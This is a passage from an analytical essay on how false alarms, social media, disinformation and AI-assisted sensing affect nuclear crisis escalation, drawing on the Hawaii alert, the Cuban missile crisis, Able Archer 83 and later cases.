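Officials received the alert on their own phones and began to cancel it at 8:10, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Alerting* (2018). Cancelling it stopped further copies from going out but sent no correction to people who had already received it. The agency first corrected the alert publicly at 8:20, on social media. The correction through the alert system itself took 38 minutes, by which time a real missile from North Korea would have landed.

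To anyone watching from abroad, thousands of frightened posts from Hawaii would have looked like strong evidence of an attack, even though they all originated with one employee. People with access to American sensors had no reason to believe the posts. A government without such sensors could have checked them only against official statements, and no authoritative public correction came for 13 minutes.

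An October 2018 workshop in California considered this problem. Its report, Technology for Global Security's *Social Media Storms and Nuclear Early Warning Systems* (2019), identifies six episodes between August 2017 and January 2018 in which social media played a part in confrontations that could have become nuclear. In one, a fake message told American civilians to leave South Korea, and US forces there quickly denied it. The participants were concerned with posts by leaders and celebrities, field reports of missile movements, and false alarms that spread online.

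They assumed that no commander would launch because of a post alone, but worried that posts might sway a judgement that was already close. In the crisis-day case where one sensor has sounded and the other is silent, the chance of attack is 32%. Suppose that reports of a launch would spread online in 95% of real attacks and on 5% of crisis days without an attack. If the reports are independent of the sensor, they raise the chance to about 90%. If people are posting because word of the sensor's alarm has leaked, it should stay at 32%. An officer with a few minutes to decide may be unable to tell which is the case.

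The workshop offers little evidence of how governments behave, because it relied on four invented crises and on lessons from other fields, such as campaigns against vaccination. According to the report, Twitter feeds appear on screens at US Strategic Command, but nobody outside knows what part they play in assessing threats. The report's most practical proposal is an independent international body that would share sensor data with all sides during a crisis. A country such as North Korea needs this most, because it has no long-range sensors and might first learn of an attack from social media.

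### AI in warning sensors

Engineers are trying to reduce false alarms with artificial intelligence. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several American projects. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to determine whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for a system that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. AI could also compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of earlier ones, or detect that a sensor is behaving oddly.

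A system of the last kind could have flagged the stray 2s of 1980, though ordinary error checks were enough to deal with those. Sunlight on clouds is harder to tell apart from a missile launch, and better recognition of heat patterns might have helped Petrov.

If there were fewer false alarms, each alarm would be more convincing. If AI cut the false-alarm rate in the example from one day in a thousand to one in ten thousand, a single alarm on a crisis day would mean a 99% chance of attack instead of 91%. That is an improvement if the new rate is correct. But no one has recorded a large nuclear attack, so developers have to train and test their software on missile tests, smaller wars and simulations. If the actual false-alarm rate in a crisis were still one in a thousand, officers would trust the alarm too much. Agahi adds that software may detect a launch well but still lack the political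 and military context needed to judge whether the launch is a threat.

Combining the data brings back the problem of shared sources. Satellites and radars are a good check on each other because they fail for different reasons. If one AI model interprets both, a flaw in the model could produce two false alarms that appear to confirm each other. A similar problem occurred in 1979, when a simulation produced matching false alarms on several screens. Designers could avoid this by using separate software to assess each sensor's data and by showing officers the raw signals as well as the combined assessment. In June 1980, officers recognised that an apparent attack was false partly because they could see the sensors' own displays.

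## What do the Cold War crises show?

Arguments about near misses often rely on two Cold War episodes, the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and the NATO exercise Able Archer 83. Later testimony from Soviet submariners made the Cuban crisis look more dangerous than Americans had known, while new evidence from East European archives suggests that many books overstated the danger of Able Archer.

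### Six days of secrecy

An American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba on 14 October 1962, and analysts identified the missiles the next day, according to the National Security Archive. President Kennedy learned of them on 16 October and told the public on 22 October. In between, he met secretly with a small group of advisers. Many of them first favoured an air strike, which would have killed Soviet soldiers. They settled on a naval blockade, which Kennedy called a "quarantine".

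That December, Kennedy said he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had been forced to act within the first day. But the secrecy that gave him time also kept Khrushchev from learning that Washington had found the missiles, so Khrushchev had no chance to reconsider before Kennedy issued a public demand that made it hard for either man to back down.

Khrushchev had not planned for this confrontation. In memoirs quoted by The Cipher Brief, he recalled hoping that the United States would discover the missiles only after they were installed, when it would be too late to do anything about them. He sent them deliberately and knew he was gambling, but the crisis was partly inadvertent because he misjudged when and how Washington would react.

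Moscow also had to control nuclear weapons in Cuba, thousands of kilometres away. In *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2025), the historian Sergey Radchenko examines whether General Issa Pliyev, the Soviet commander there, could have used short-range nuclear weapons on his own authority. A draft order of 8 September would have let him do so against an American landing, but nobody signed or sent it. On 22 October the Kremlin apparently forbade any nuclear use without its permission. Radchenko concludes that Pliyev probably never had the authority, though the Soviet record is incomplete. Moscow repeated the ban several times, which suggests that it was unsure of its control.

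### 27 October 1962

Three incidents on a single day could have widened the crisis.

| Incident | Who acted | Type of escalation | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Soviet missile crew shot down a U-2 over Cuba | Local commanders, without an order from Moscow | Accidental (unauthorised act) | Kennedy did not retaliate |
| Another U-2 strayed over Soviet territory | A pilot who had lost his way | Accidental (navigation error) | Moscow did not treat the flight as the start of an attack |
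| American ships dropped signalling charges near the submarine B-59 | The US Navy, under a procedure Kennedy knew about | Inadvertent | Officers on board calmed the captain |

The Soviet crew fired two missiles at the first U-2 at 11:19 a.m. Washington time, killing its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson, according to *Black Saturday, October 27, 1962* (2012), a post on the blog JFK+50. Soviet forces in Cuba had orders to hold their fire unless attacked, but HistoryNet reports that some commanders thought the orders allowed them to shoot if they sensed an attack coming. The crew shot down the aircraft deliberately, but from Khrushchev's point of view the act was unauthorised.

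Washington could not see that difference, so a missile from a Soviet battery looked like a decision by the Soviet government. Jervis described the same mistake in the quarrel over Samoa. Kennedy's advisers had agreed days earlier that the United States should bomb any site that shot down a U-2, but Kennedy held back. Air & Space Forces Magazine suggests that Anderson's death may have helped avert a nuclear war. That is plausible if his death convinced both leaders that they were losing control of events.

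The second pilot, Captain Charles Maultsby, lost his way over the North Pole and entered Soviet airspace above Chukotka, in the Soviet far east. Officials in Washington feared that Moscow would take the flight for a last reconnaissance before a nuclear strike. For an hour and a quarter, the Air Force knew that the aircraft was missing but told neither Kennedy nor his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, according to the National Security Archive's *Missing Over the Soviet Union* (2008). If Khrushchev had demanded an explanation during that time, Kennedy could not have given one. Kennedy's comment is usually quoted as "There's always some SOB who doesn't get the word", and the National Security Archive (2022) includes part of it in its account of the day.

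### What happened on B-59?

The Soviet Union had sent four diesel submarines towards Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. American destroyers found one of them, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges, small explosives meant to signal a submarine to surface. Kennedy and his advisers had discussed the procedure, and the Pentagon had issued a notice explaining it, but nobody in Washington knew about the nuclear torpedoes.

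*Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, the best-known account, describes about four hours of explosions beside the hull, temperatures of 45 to 50°C and men fainting from bad air. Orlov led the radio intercept team on board. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach the General Staff. After an especially strong blast, he ordered the nuclear torpedo readied and shouted, "Maybe the war has already started up there". He then consulted Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and the political officer, and decided to surface.

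Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, placed the dangerous moment later, after B-59 had surfaced at night to charge its batteries. In his account, which the National Security Archive published with other testimony, aircraft flew over with searchlights and fired their guns. Savitsky thought the war had begun, called for an urgent dive and ordered the torpedo prepared. A signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway and delayed Savitsky. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and called him back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

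Arkhipov's only known public account, from 1997, supports part of Ketov's version. He described aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres above the tower and firing more than 300 shells. He said the captain could have ordered a dive "instinctively, without contemplation", and that nobody underwater would then have wondered whether the aircraft had been aiming at the submarine. But he presented the dive as hypothetical, and did not mention his own part or say that anyone had ordered the torpedo readied.

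The historian Serhii Plokhy combines the two sequences. In his version, as The American Scholar summarises it, Arkhipov calmed Savitsky long enough for B-59 to surface, and the aircraft then alarmed Savitsky again. Popular accounts simplify the story further. In Nautilus, for example, two officers want to launch and Arkhipov vetoes them, whereas Orlov described a consultation with no vote or veto.

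The documents are inconclusive. The commanders' draft report of December 1962 does not mention the incident, perhaps because they wanted to hide it. In 2022 Russia released more than 30 military documents, which the Wilson Center describes as covering the missile deployment, the troops and instructions for meeting foreign vessels. But the files on the submarine operation remain closed. Radchenko notes that the story depends on contradictory oral history, and he agrees with another historian that the chance of Savitsky's actions leading to nuclear war was "exceedingly small".

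Neither Orlov nor Ketov witnessed the exchange on the tower, so the dialogue is unconfirmed. The circumstances are much more certain. Captain Savitsky had a nuclear weapon and had lost contact with his superiors. The US Navy was using explosives to send him a message and did not know what he carried. These circumstances make B-59 a good example of how inadvertent escalation can begin, even if Savitsky was never close to firing.

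### Cables, bicycles and Radio Moscow

Kennedy and Khrushchev had no direct line. Khrushchev's private letter of 26 October took about half a day to reach Washington from the American embassy in Moscow, because staff had to translate, encode and transmit it. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later recalled giving his coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle.

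Radio was much faster, but it did not always help. On 27 October Radio Moscow broadcast a second letter from Khrushchev, in which he demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. In his first letter, sent privately, he had asked only for a promise not to invade Cuba. Kennedy's advisers now had to make sense of two different offers, and some wondered whether Khrushchev was still in charge. The public demand also made a compromise harder, because Kennedy would seem to be abandoning Turkey, an ally, under pressure if he agreed.

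Kennedy replied publicly to the first letter. That evening his brother Robert privately told Dobrynin that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey if Moscow kept this secret. Khrushchev accepted the next day. He feared an American attack within hours, so he had Radio Moscow broadcast his answer instead of waiting for diplomatic cables. Fast mass communication helped end the crisis. The broadcast also made his acceptance more credible, because he could hardly take it back after giving it in public.

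The Soviet Union publicly agreed to withdraw its missiles from Cuba. The United States removed its own missiles from Turkey later and "quietly", according to NTI's *Ask the Experts* (2022). Khrushchev could announce the withdrawal partly because Kennedy could keep the American concession secret. The Cuban missile crisis is therefore better evidence for having both a fast public channel and a secret one than for speed or secrecy alone.

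### The hotline and its condition today

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct link, and it opened that August. It carried written messages by teleprinter, which gave each side time to translate carefully and think before answering. Leaders used the link during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 to explain the movements of their fleets.

A hotline would have helped with only some of the dangers of 1962. Kennedy could have used one to explain Maultsby's flight once he knew about it, and Khrushchev could have said that he had not ordered the attack on Anderson. Neither leader could have reached Savitsky, who was cut off from his own headquarters.

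Radchenko gives a recent case in which direct contact seems to have worked. In autumn 2022 American officials thought Russia might be preparing to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine, and they quickly contacted the Kremlin with threats and reassurances. It is uncertain whether Vladimir Putin intended to use the weapons, so nobody can say how much difference the contact made.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit organisation, doubts that today's hotlines would work as well. In *Lost Signals*, a report for the institute, Murphy (2026) asks whether leaders can still trust these links when they need them most, and recommends political and technical measures. The institute's earlier report, *Securing the Signal* (2025), sets out four scenarios and ways to reduce the danger in each. Some of the threats it describes are technical, such as cyber attacks and deepfakes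 (convincing fake recordings of a person). Others are political, such as a government refusing to answer or using the line to make threats.

Better equipment can address only the technical threats. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the line was available. To prevent such refusals, governments would have to agree in advance to answer, and keep to that agreement even when they were angry.

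The Institute for Security and Technology also objects that each existing line connects only two countries. Nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs, so a full set of bilateral lines would be cumbersome, and a crisis could involve three of these states at once. The institute's CATALINK project aims to build a resilient global communications system instead. *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations*, the institute's account of a workshop in Geneva, describes the existing lines as one of the quiet successes of nuclear risk reduction, but says their designers did not plan for today's technology.

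### Able Archer 83

In November 1983, NATO rehearsed how it would decide to use nuclear weapons in a war with the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. The exercise, Able Archer 83, was the last part of a yearly series. In its scenario, Soviet forces invaded West Germany with chemical weapons, and NATO responded with nuclear strikes on East European cities and then an all-out attack. Staff at command posts practised the messages and procedures. Relations were already bad, and American medium-range missiles were about to arrive in Europe.

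During the exercise, Soviet air bases in East Germany and Poland were unusually active, and some missile sites raised their alert level and held launch drills. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then the intelligence chief of US air forces in Europe, advised against raising the American alert in response. He later became convinced that war had been close. An article in The Conversation on Nate Jones's book about the episode compares his restraint with that of Stanislav Petrov, who had dismissed a false missile alarm that September.

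At Perroots's urging, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed the evidence. In its 1990 report, declassified in 2015, the board concluded that the United States may inadvertently have placed relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". It thought Soviet military leaders may have been seriously concerned that the exercise was cover for a real attack, but admitted that it was hard to gauge how deep their concern was. The board's conclusions contradicted a 1984 intelligence estimate, which had found that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war.

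Miles makes a detailed case against the war scare in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). He traces most versions of the story to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer secretly working for Britain. Gordievsky recalled an urgent telegram linking an alert at American bases to preparations for a first strike, but no one has found it in the archives. Miles accepts that Gordievsky may have seen a report of a rumour, since KGB stations had to pass on alarming information even when they doubted it.

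RYaN, a Soviet-led intelligence project to detect preparations for a nuclear attack, is also a large part of the story. Its planners wanted to enter signs such as full car parks at government buildings, blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock into a computer. In 1983 they were still arguing over which signs to include, and they did not settle the final list of 292 until 1986. Miles concludes that Soviet leaders would not have relied on such a system to decide when to strike.

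East European military reports described Able Archer as a routine exercise. East German planners knew much of its script in advance, and their spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. Soviet officers said they monitored NATO's nuclear communications and expected to recognise a real release order. The Politburo, the Soviet leadership's main decision-making body, had held an emergency meeting when Soviet pilots shot down a Korean airliner two months before the exercise, but at its first meeting after the exercise it discussed only domestic matters.

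The timing of the alert is among Miles's best evidence. The alert ended on 9 November, when, by his account, the exercise scenario turned to nuclear use. A government that feared a surprise attack under cover of the exercise would have had the most reason to stay ready that day. Officers at the missile sites had heard that the extra vigilance was for the Soviet national holiday on 7 November.

This evidence is incomplete because much of the Soviet record, including the KGB's archive, remains closed. Former officials also had reasons to deny that they had panicked, and Gordievsky had reasons to make his information seem important. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, was making decisions from his sickbed, so formal meetings may not reflect all his fears. But his bodyguards recalled no emergency visits, and several people close to the leadership said the exercise never came up.

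The evidence therefore weighs heavily against the claim that Soviet leaders nearly struck first because of Able Archer. But it does not show that 1983 was safe. In June of that year, Andropov told Averell Harriman, a former US ambassador, that war might come through miscalculation. Perroots's decision not to match the Soviet alert looks sensible either way. If Soviet commanders were frightened, matching it could have frightened them more, and if they were only showing that they were ready, he lost little by waiting.

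The National Security Council had also kept President Reagan, the vice-president and the Joint Chiefs out of the exercise to make it clear that this was only a rehearsal. Miles's evidence suggests that the Soviets understood. If so, Able Archer illustrates how advance signals and good intelligence can keep an exercise from causing inadvertent escalation.

### Luck or good judgement?

McNamara said that both sides had "lucked out" in 1962. Hatfield (2013), in *Luck in war*, contrasts this with the claim by Donald Rumsfeld, a later defense secretary, that resolve and courage had won the Cold War. Plokhy, in *A nuclear crisis is closer than you think*, agrees with McNamara and credits "sheer luck" more than Kennedy's wisdom.

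The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas thinks ignoring luck is dangerous. In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), he argues that people are overconfident about controlling nuclear crises because they have failed to learn from past ones. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020), he adds that scholars have not accounted for luck, though political and military leaders have long acknowledged it. *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), a Chatham House study by Patricia Lewis, Heather Williams, Pelopidas and Sasan Aghlani, reviewed cases in which nuclear weapons were nearly used and found that individuals had several times prevented disaster, often by disobeying procedures.

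The opposite reading emphasises the leaders' caution. When Fidel Castro, Cuba's leader, urged Khrushchev to attack the United States with nuclear weapons, Khrushchev was horrified. Radchenko notes that both Khrushchev and Kennedy had lived through the Second World War, in which Khrushchev lost a son. Radchenko also finds no sign that Moscow intended to authorise a nuclear strike from Cuba. On this view, even after an incident at sea or in the air, both leaders would still have tried hard to avoid war.

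Restraint in 1962 does not prove that deterrence worked as intended. Weiner (2023) criticises arguments that assume leaders avoided war because they practised deterrence skilfully.

One way to separate luck from judgement is to ask whether the outcome depended on something nobody had arranged for that purpose. Kennedy's refusal to bomb the missile site was a judgement. Arkhipov's advice was also a judgement, but his presence was partly luck. As the brigade's only chief of staff, he could be aboard just one of the four submarines with nuclear torpedoes, so an equally frightened captain on another boat would not have had his advice. Maultsby's safe return owed a good deal to luck, because his own commanders had lost track of him.

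### How close is close?

Radchenko objects that there is no objective measure of the "brink". People may mean that few steps remained before nuclear war, that little time remained, or that war was likely, and one of these can be true without the others. For B-59 to have started a nuclear war, for instance, Savitsky would have had to fire, the torpedo to destroy an American ship, and Kennedy to answer with nuclear weapons. Historians who agree on every fact about the submarine could defend either a 12.5% risk of nuclear war, if each step had an even chance of following the one before, or a 0.1% risk, if each had a one-in-ten chance.

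According to Bunn, Kennedy guessed that the chance of nuclear war was one in three. His guess is useful evidence of how the crisis felt to the person with the most information on the American side, and it helps explain his caution, but it is not a measurement of the risk. Kennedy did not know about the nuclear torpedoes, which might have raised his estimate, or about Khrushchev's reaction to Castro, which might have lowered it.

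Other estimates also depend on judgement. Hellman, in a chapter for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, suggests that the worst month of the crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of all the nuclear risk in the 66 years from 1955, but only 0.13% of the time. That month would then have been at least 75 times as dangerous as the average month. This comparison doesn't give the absolute risk, because it would be the same whether the total risk over the period was 2% or 50%.

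A simple calculation supports Schelling's comparison of crisis survivors to someone who has played Russian roulette once. Suppose someone thinks the 1962 crisis was equally likely to have carried a one-in-three risk of nuclear war or a 1% risk. The chance of a peaceful ending was 67% in the first case and 99% in the second, so the peaceful ending should lower their belief in the higher risk from 50% to only about 40%. Surviving five crises of the same kind would lower it to about 12%, but few crises have been as serious as the one in 1962.

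The record also suffers from survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that came through a danger. Every nuclear crisis available for study ended without nuclear war, and one that didn't might have left few historians to study it. The officers involved therefore all seem to have made the right choice in the end, which can make human judgement look more dependable than it is.

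In another chapter for the Johns Hopkins laboratory, Bennett argues that there are too few cases for ordinary statistics, but that studying each one closely can show how one event led to another. By that standard, the evidence from 27 October is strong. It shows that during a crisis, forces can act without their leaders' knowledge and a signal can look like an attack to the people receiving it, but it cannot show how often such events would end in war.

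Even the list of cases is unreliable. Dramatic stories attract attention, as the continued interest in the Able Archer scare suggests, so some famous near misses may not have been near misses at all. Other incidents may still be secret. The Soviet submarine commanders tried to keep the events on B-59 quiet for almost 40 years, and Kennedy died without learning of them.

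## Does faster public information make escalation more likely?

In 1962 Kennedy had six days to think about the missiles in Cuba before the public learned of them. A leader today would probably have much less time, and many researchers believe this makes escalation more likely. They describe several ways it could happen, though there is little evidence for most of them. Fast news can also help leaders end a crisis.

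### The Cuban crisis with social media

Jablanski, Lin and Trinkunas (2020) imagine the Cuban missile crisis in the age of social media in *Retweets to Midnight*, the opening essay of *Three Tweets to Midnight*, a collection of studies on nuclear risk and online information. In their version, open-source investigators, working from public material such as commercial satellite images, find the missiles and publish the pictures on 12 October, ten days before Kennedy's actual speech. Foreign agents spread doubts about the evidence. News of the U-2's loss over Cuba breaks within the hour. When Kennedy chooses a blockade, officials who wanted an invasion leak the plan through anonymous accounts to try to change his mind. Under this pressure, he may no longer be free to choose which of Khrushchev's letters to answer.

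Some of this is doubtful. Radio Moscow broadcast Khrushchev's second letter in 1962, so it was public then too, and Kennedy still answered the first. The satellites might also have prevented the crisis, because Khrushchev was counting on secrecy and might never have sent the missiles without it. Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr (2020), in *Crisis Stability and the Impact of the Information Ecosystem*, think a crisis like Cuba is less likely now because each side would detect such a deployment earlier.

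The thought experiment is more convincing about the first week. Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr note that the White House persuaded the New York Times and the Washington Post to delay their stories until Kennedy had spoken. They think such a delay would be unlikely today. Without it, Kennedy might have had to choose while many of his advisers still favoured an air strike.

### Less time to answer

Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr observe that leaders often face political pressure to respond to an event before anyone has confirmed what happened. The danger depends on how quickly corrections arrive. Suppose half of the false reports still in circulation are corrected every four hours. A false report then has an 84% chance of remaining uncorrected after one hour and a 12.5% chance after 12 hours. If corrections come twice as fast, the chance is still 12.5% when leaders respond after six hours instead of 12,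 but 71% when they respond after one hour. In this model, speed is harmful only when the pressure to respond speeds up more than corrections do.

The telegraph raised the same problem in July 1914. Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to accept its demands, and eight days later Germany gave Russia 12 hours to stop mobilising its army. The historian David Nickles argues in *Under the Wire* (2003) that telegrams sped up crises and left diplomats less time to think. But on 29 July a telegram from Kaiser Wilhelm II led Tsar Nicholas II to call off a general mobilisation, though his ministers and generals persuaded him to order it again the next day. The telegraph had connected Europe's capitals for about sixty years, through many crises that ended peacefully. The rush of 1914 probably owed more to the belief that moving first gave an advantage than to the telegraph.

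Slow news has both caused and prevented wars. *Escalation by Tweet* (Williams and Drew, 2020), a King's College London report, gives the example of the War of 1812. A British request for peace took three weeks to reach the United States, and by then President Madison had declared war. In 1861, by contrast, an American warship seized two Confederate envoys from a British mail ship. No telegraph cable was working across the Atlantic, so each message between London and Washington took about two weeks, and many historians think the delay helped both governments calm down.

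### Secrecy and satellite pictures

Leaders can retreat more easily if few people know what happened. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson describes how Soviet pilots fought American pilots during the Korean War. American intelligence knew, but Washington kept quiet because officials feared that an angry public would demand a wider war. Moscow also hid the pilots' role, so both governments could keep the fighting limited.

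Commercial satellites make this kind of silence harder to maintain. After India bombed what it called a militant camp in Pakistan in February 2019, analysts found satellite pictures in which the buildings were still standing. The pictures could have pushed India to strike again to prove that it could. But they also supported Pakistan's claim that the strike had done little damage, which gave Pakistan less reason to respond harshly.

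A delay in bad news can also help prevent escalation. In January 2020 Iran fired missiles at American troops in Iraq to avenge the American killing of General Qasem Soleimani. President Trump announced the next morning that no Americans had been harmed, and he did not retaliate. Military doctors later diagnosed brain injuries in more than 100 of the troops. Trump would have been under more pressure to strike back if the public had known this on the first day.

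Governments can sometimes keep the benefits of secrecy after a secret has leaked. In February 2018 American aircraft killed an uncertain number of Russian mercenaries in Syria. News of the deaths spread quickly on Russian social media, but Moscow denied that its armed forces had taken part, Washington did not press the point, and neither side escalated. This is only one case, but it suggests that what governments officially admit can matter more than what the public can find out.

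### Public threats and audience costs

Audience costs are the political support a leader loses at home by making a public threat and then backing down. The political scientist James Fearon set out the theory in 1994. Suppose Blue's president counts a war over the disputed islands as a loss of 20 and giving them up as a loss of 5. The president would rather give them up, and Red knows it. The president then threatens war in public, so that backing down would add a loss of 16 in political support. Giving up the islands would now be a total loss of 21, so the president would rather fight.

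Audience costs can prevent a war. If Blue's leader makes a public threat, retreating from it would be politically damaging, so the threat is believable and Red may back down before anyone shoots. But if Red's leader makes a similar threat before hearing of Blue's, both leaders would rather fight than retreat. Social media makes this more likely by letting leaders commit themselves within minutes, but it also lets each see the other's commitment sooner.

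Michael Tomz tested the theory in 2007 with a survey of American adults. Among those who read about a president who stayed out of a foreign invasion, 33% disapproved. Among those who read about a president who threatened to use force and then stayed out, 49% disapproved. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger found in 2016 that part of this penalty is for making the threat at all. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in 2012 that the penalty shrinks when the president explains that new information changed the decision. A fast correction could therefore give a leader a good excuse to back down.

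The historical evidence is weaker than the experimental evidence. In 2012, Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen great-power crises and found little sign that audience costs had decided the outcomes. Leaders often word their threats vaguely enough to leave themselves a way out.

Harris and Lin-Greenberg (2024) found in *Cheap Tweets?* that people generally take threats on social media as seriously as formal ones. In surveys in 2021, they showed people imaginary American threats against Iran, either as tweets or as White House statements. On a five-point credibility scale, 977 members of the American public gave the statements 3.30 and the tweets 3.22, while foreign policy experts in the United States, India and Singapore gave the statements 3.10 and the tweets 3.11. Capital letters and exclamation marks made no difference. About 73% of respondents thought that governments produce tweets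 in the same way as official statements, according to *Research suggests leaders' social media posts are taken just as seriously as formal statements* (Dizikes, 2024). A leader who posts in anger may therefore seem to speak for the whole government.

An experiment in Pakistan in 2022 came closer to measuring escalation. Its 1,687 participants, all social media users, read that Indian missiles had killed ten Pakistanis. They then read a threatening or calming message, presented as a tweet or a press release, from a prime minister of the party they supported. The wording was based on drafts by serving security officials, who used more emotional language for the tweets. The table gives the effect of reading a threat instead of a calming message, on a scale from −1 to +1.

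| Outcome | Threat in a press release | Threat in a tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Support for retaliatory strikes | +0.08 | +0.22 |
| Willingness to join a street protest against India | About 0 | +0.10 |
| Correct recall of the number of casualties | +0.07 | −0.10 |

The gap in support for retaliation is roughly two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the effect on willingness to protest could easily be due to chance. Because the tweets and press releases were worded differently, the experiment cannot show whether the medium or the emotional language increased support for retaliation. It also measured what citizens want, which a government may ignore.

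### False reports that reach leaders

In December 2016 a website called AWD News published an invented story in which Israel's defence minister threatened a nuclear attack on Pakistan if it sent troops to Syria. The story identified the minister as Moshe Yaalon, who had left that post months earlier. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, nevertheless replied on Twitter that Israel "forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too". Israel's defence ministry answered, also on Twitter, that the story was false. Asif then wrote that Pakistan's nuclear weapons were only a deterrent.

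This is good evidence that a crude fake can provoke a senior minister into making a nuclear threat, but poor evidence that such a threat leads to war. Asif could not order a launch alone, the two countries were not in a crisis, and Israel could correct the story as publicly and quickly as Asif had responded to it. If both countries' forces had already been on alert, an Israeli officer might have had to treat Asif's post as a warning of attack before anyone discovered that he was responding to a fake story.

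The stakes were higher on 15 November 2022, when a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów, near the border with Ukraine. Russia was bombarding Ukraine that day, and an attack on Poland could have drawn the rest of NATO into the war. The Associated Press, relying on one unnamed American intelligence official, reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, also blamed Russia and called for action.

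Poland put some of its forces on higher alert, but its foreign ministry said only that the missile was Russian-made, which was true of many Ukrainian missiles too. About half a day after the explosion, President Biden said the missile's path made a launch from Russia unlikely. Polish and NATO leaders then said it had probably been a Ukrainian air-defence missile, and the Associated Press withdrew its report.

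The false report made headlines around the world but does not seem to have changed any important military decision. NATO had its own tracking data and could wait, since a single explosion in a village did not threaten its ability to defend itself. Waiting half a day would have been much harder for a state that had no such data or feared losing its nuclear missiles to the next strike.

### Mistakes, lies and provocations

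Williams and Drew describe how social media could worsen a crisis through inadvertent, deliberate or catalytic escalation. Inadvertent escalation can begin with what they call collateral messaging, when a leader writes for people at home and a foreign government takes offence. Freedman and Williams, in a book published by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, give a diplomatic example from August 2018. Canada's foreign minister, Chrystia Freeland, called on Twitter for the release of two imprisoned Saudis. The post was aimed at Canadians, but Saudi Arabia expelled Canada's ambassador and halted flights between the countries.

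In the deliberate pathway, a government spreads falsehoods to gain an advantage. In October 2022, according to CSIS's *Six Days in October*, Russian state media reported that Ukraine had nearly finished a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. The claim was false. *Introduction: Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat* (Drollette, 2026) summarises the analyst Polina Sinovets's argument that Moscow wanted to justify a possible nuclear strike of its own in advance, and so intimidate Ukraine and its allies while 20,000 to 30,000 Russian troops withdrew from the Kherson region.

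Public channels also helped to discredit the claim. The United States, Britain and France rejected it in a joint statement. Russia had offered a photograph as evidence, and Slovenia's government recognised it as one that the Slovenian radioactive waste agency had taken in 2010. International inspectors visited the Ukrainian sites that Russia had named and found no sign of such work.

Williams and Drew illustrate the catalytic pathway with a forged Pentagon press release, which said that an American bomber had accidentally dropped a dummy nuclear bomb on a building in Lithuania. The release circulated on Russian social media, and similar stories have often spread from there to Russian news outlets and then around the world. Automated accounts make it hard to tell who is behind such a story.

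There is no well-documented case of an outsider's online falsehood causing two nuclear-armed states to fight. Freedman points out in his foreword to the King's College report that a false story usually needs an audience already inclined to believe it. That need offers less protection between rivals who already expect the worst of each other. Williams and Drew conclude that online posts are unlikely to start a crisis but could speed up one already under way.

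### Too many messages

Even true and well-meant messages can confuse an opponent if there are too many of them. Williams and Drew counted posts about the confrontation between the United States and Iran from 31 December 2019 to 9 January 2020. Three American officials sent 136 posts, half of which were Trump's, and three Iranian officials sent 35. On 3 and 4 January, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo posted 23 messages about his calls to foreign leaders, stressing that Washington wanted peace. On 4 January, Trump threatened to hit 52 Iranian sites "very fast and very hard".

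Iranian officials had to guess which of these posts reflected American policy. Neither country had an embassy in the other's capital, but Swiss diplomats carried private messages between them, which Tehran could compare with the posts. The crisis subsided soon after Iran's missile attack. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the case is weak evidence of how a nuclear-armed state would react to the same confusion.

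The defence analyst Rebecca Hersman thinks that several of these dangers could combine. In *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age* (2020), she compares escalation to a wormhole, a shortcut through space, rather than a ladder. States competing through propaganda and cyber operations could suddenly find themselves in a nuclear crisis without first fighting a conventional war. This could happen through a "fake-out", in which leaders act on a convincing falsehood before anyone exposes it. Leaders could also know that a story is false or incomplete but act anyway because their public believes it.

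Hersman suggests that such competition could make a nuclear crisis more likely even as conventional war becomes less likely. She identifies paths to escalation that the ladder model leaves out, but she has few real examples. Asif's tweet comes close to a fake-out, but it did not lead to action.

### AI-generated falsehoods

Artificial intelligence makes falsehoods easier to produce and harder to recognise. Herbert Lin, who co-wrote the Cuban thought experiment, argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (*AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, 2026) that language models let people with little expertise produce huge amounts of new text and, increasingly, images and video. Fake eyewitness accounts, intelligence reports and satellite data could give analysts more leads than they can check and leave leaders less time to decide.

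Suppose a team can check 200 reports a day and cannot tell beforehand which ones matter. If 1,000 reports arrive in a day, it will check about 20% of the important ones. If fakes raise the total to 10,000, it will check only about 2%. In practice, analysts would favour sources they already trust, which limits the damage but could lead them to miss a true report from an unfamiliar source. Lin supports his case with three invented scenarios, so his argument is about what could happen.

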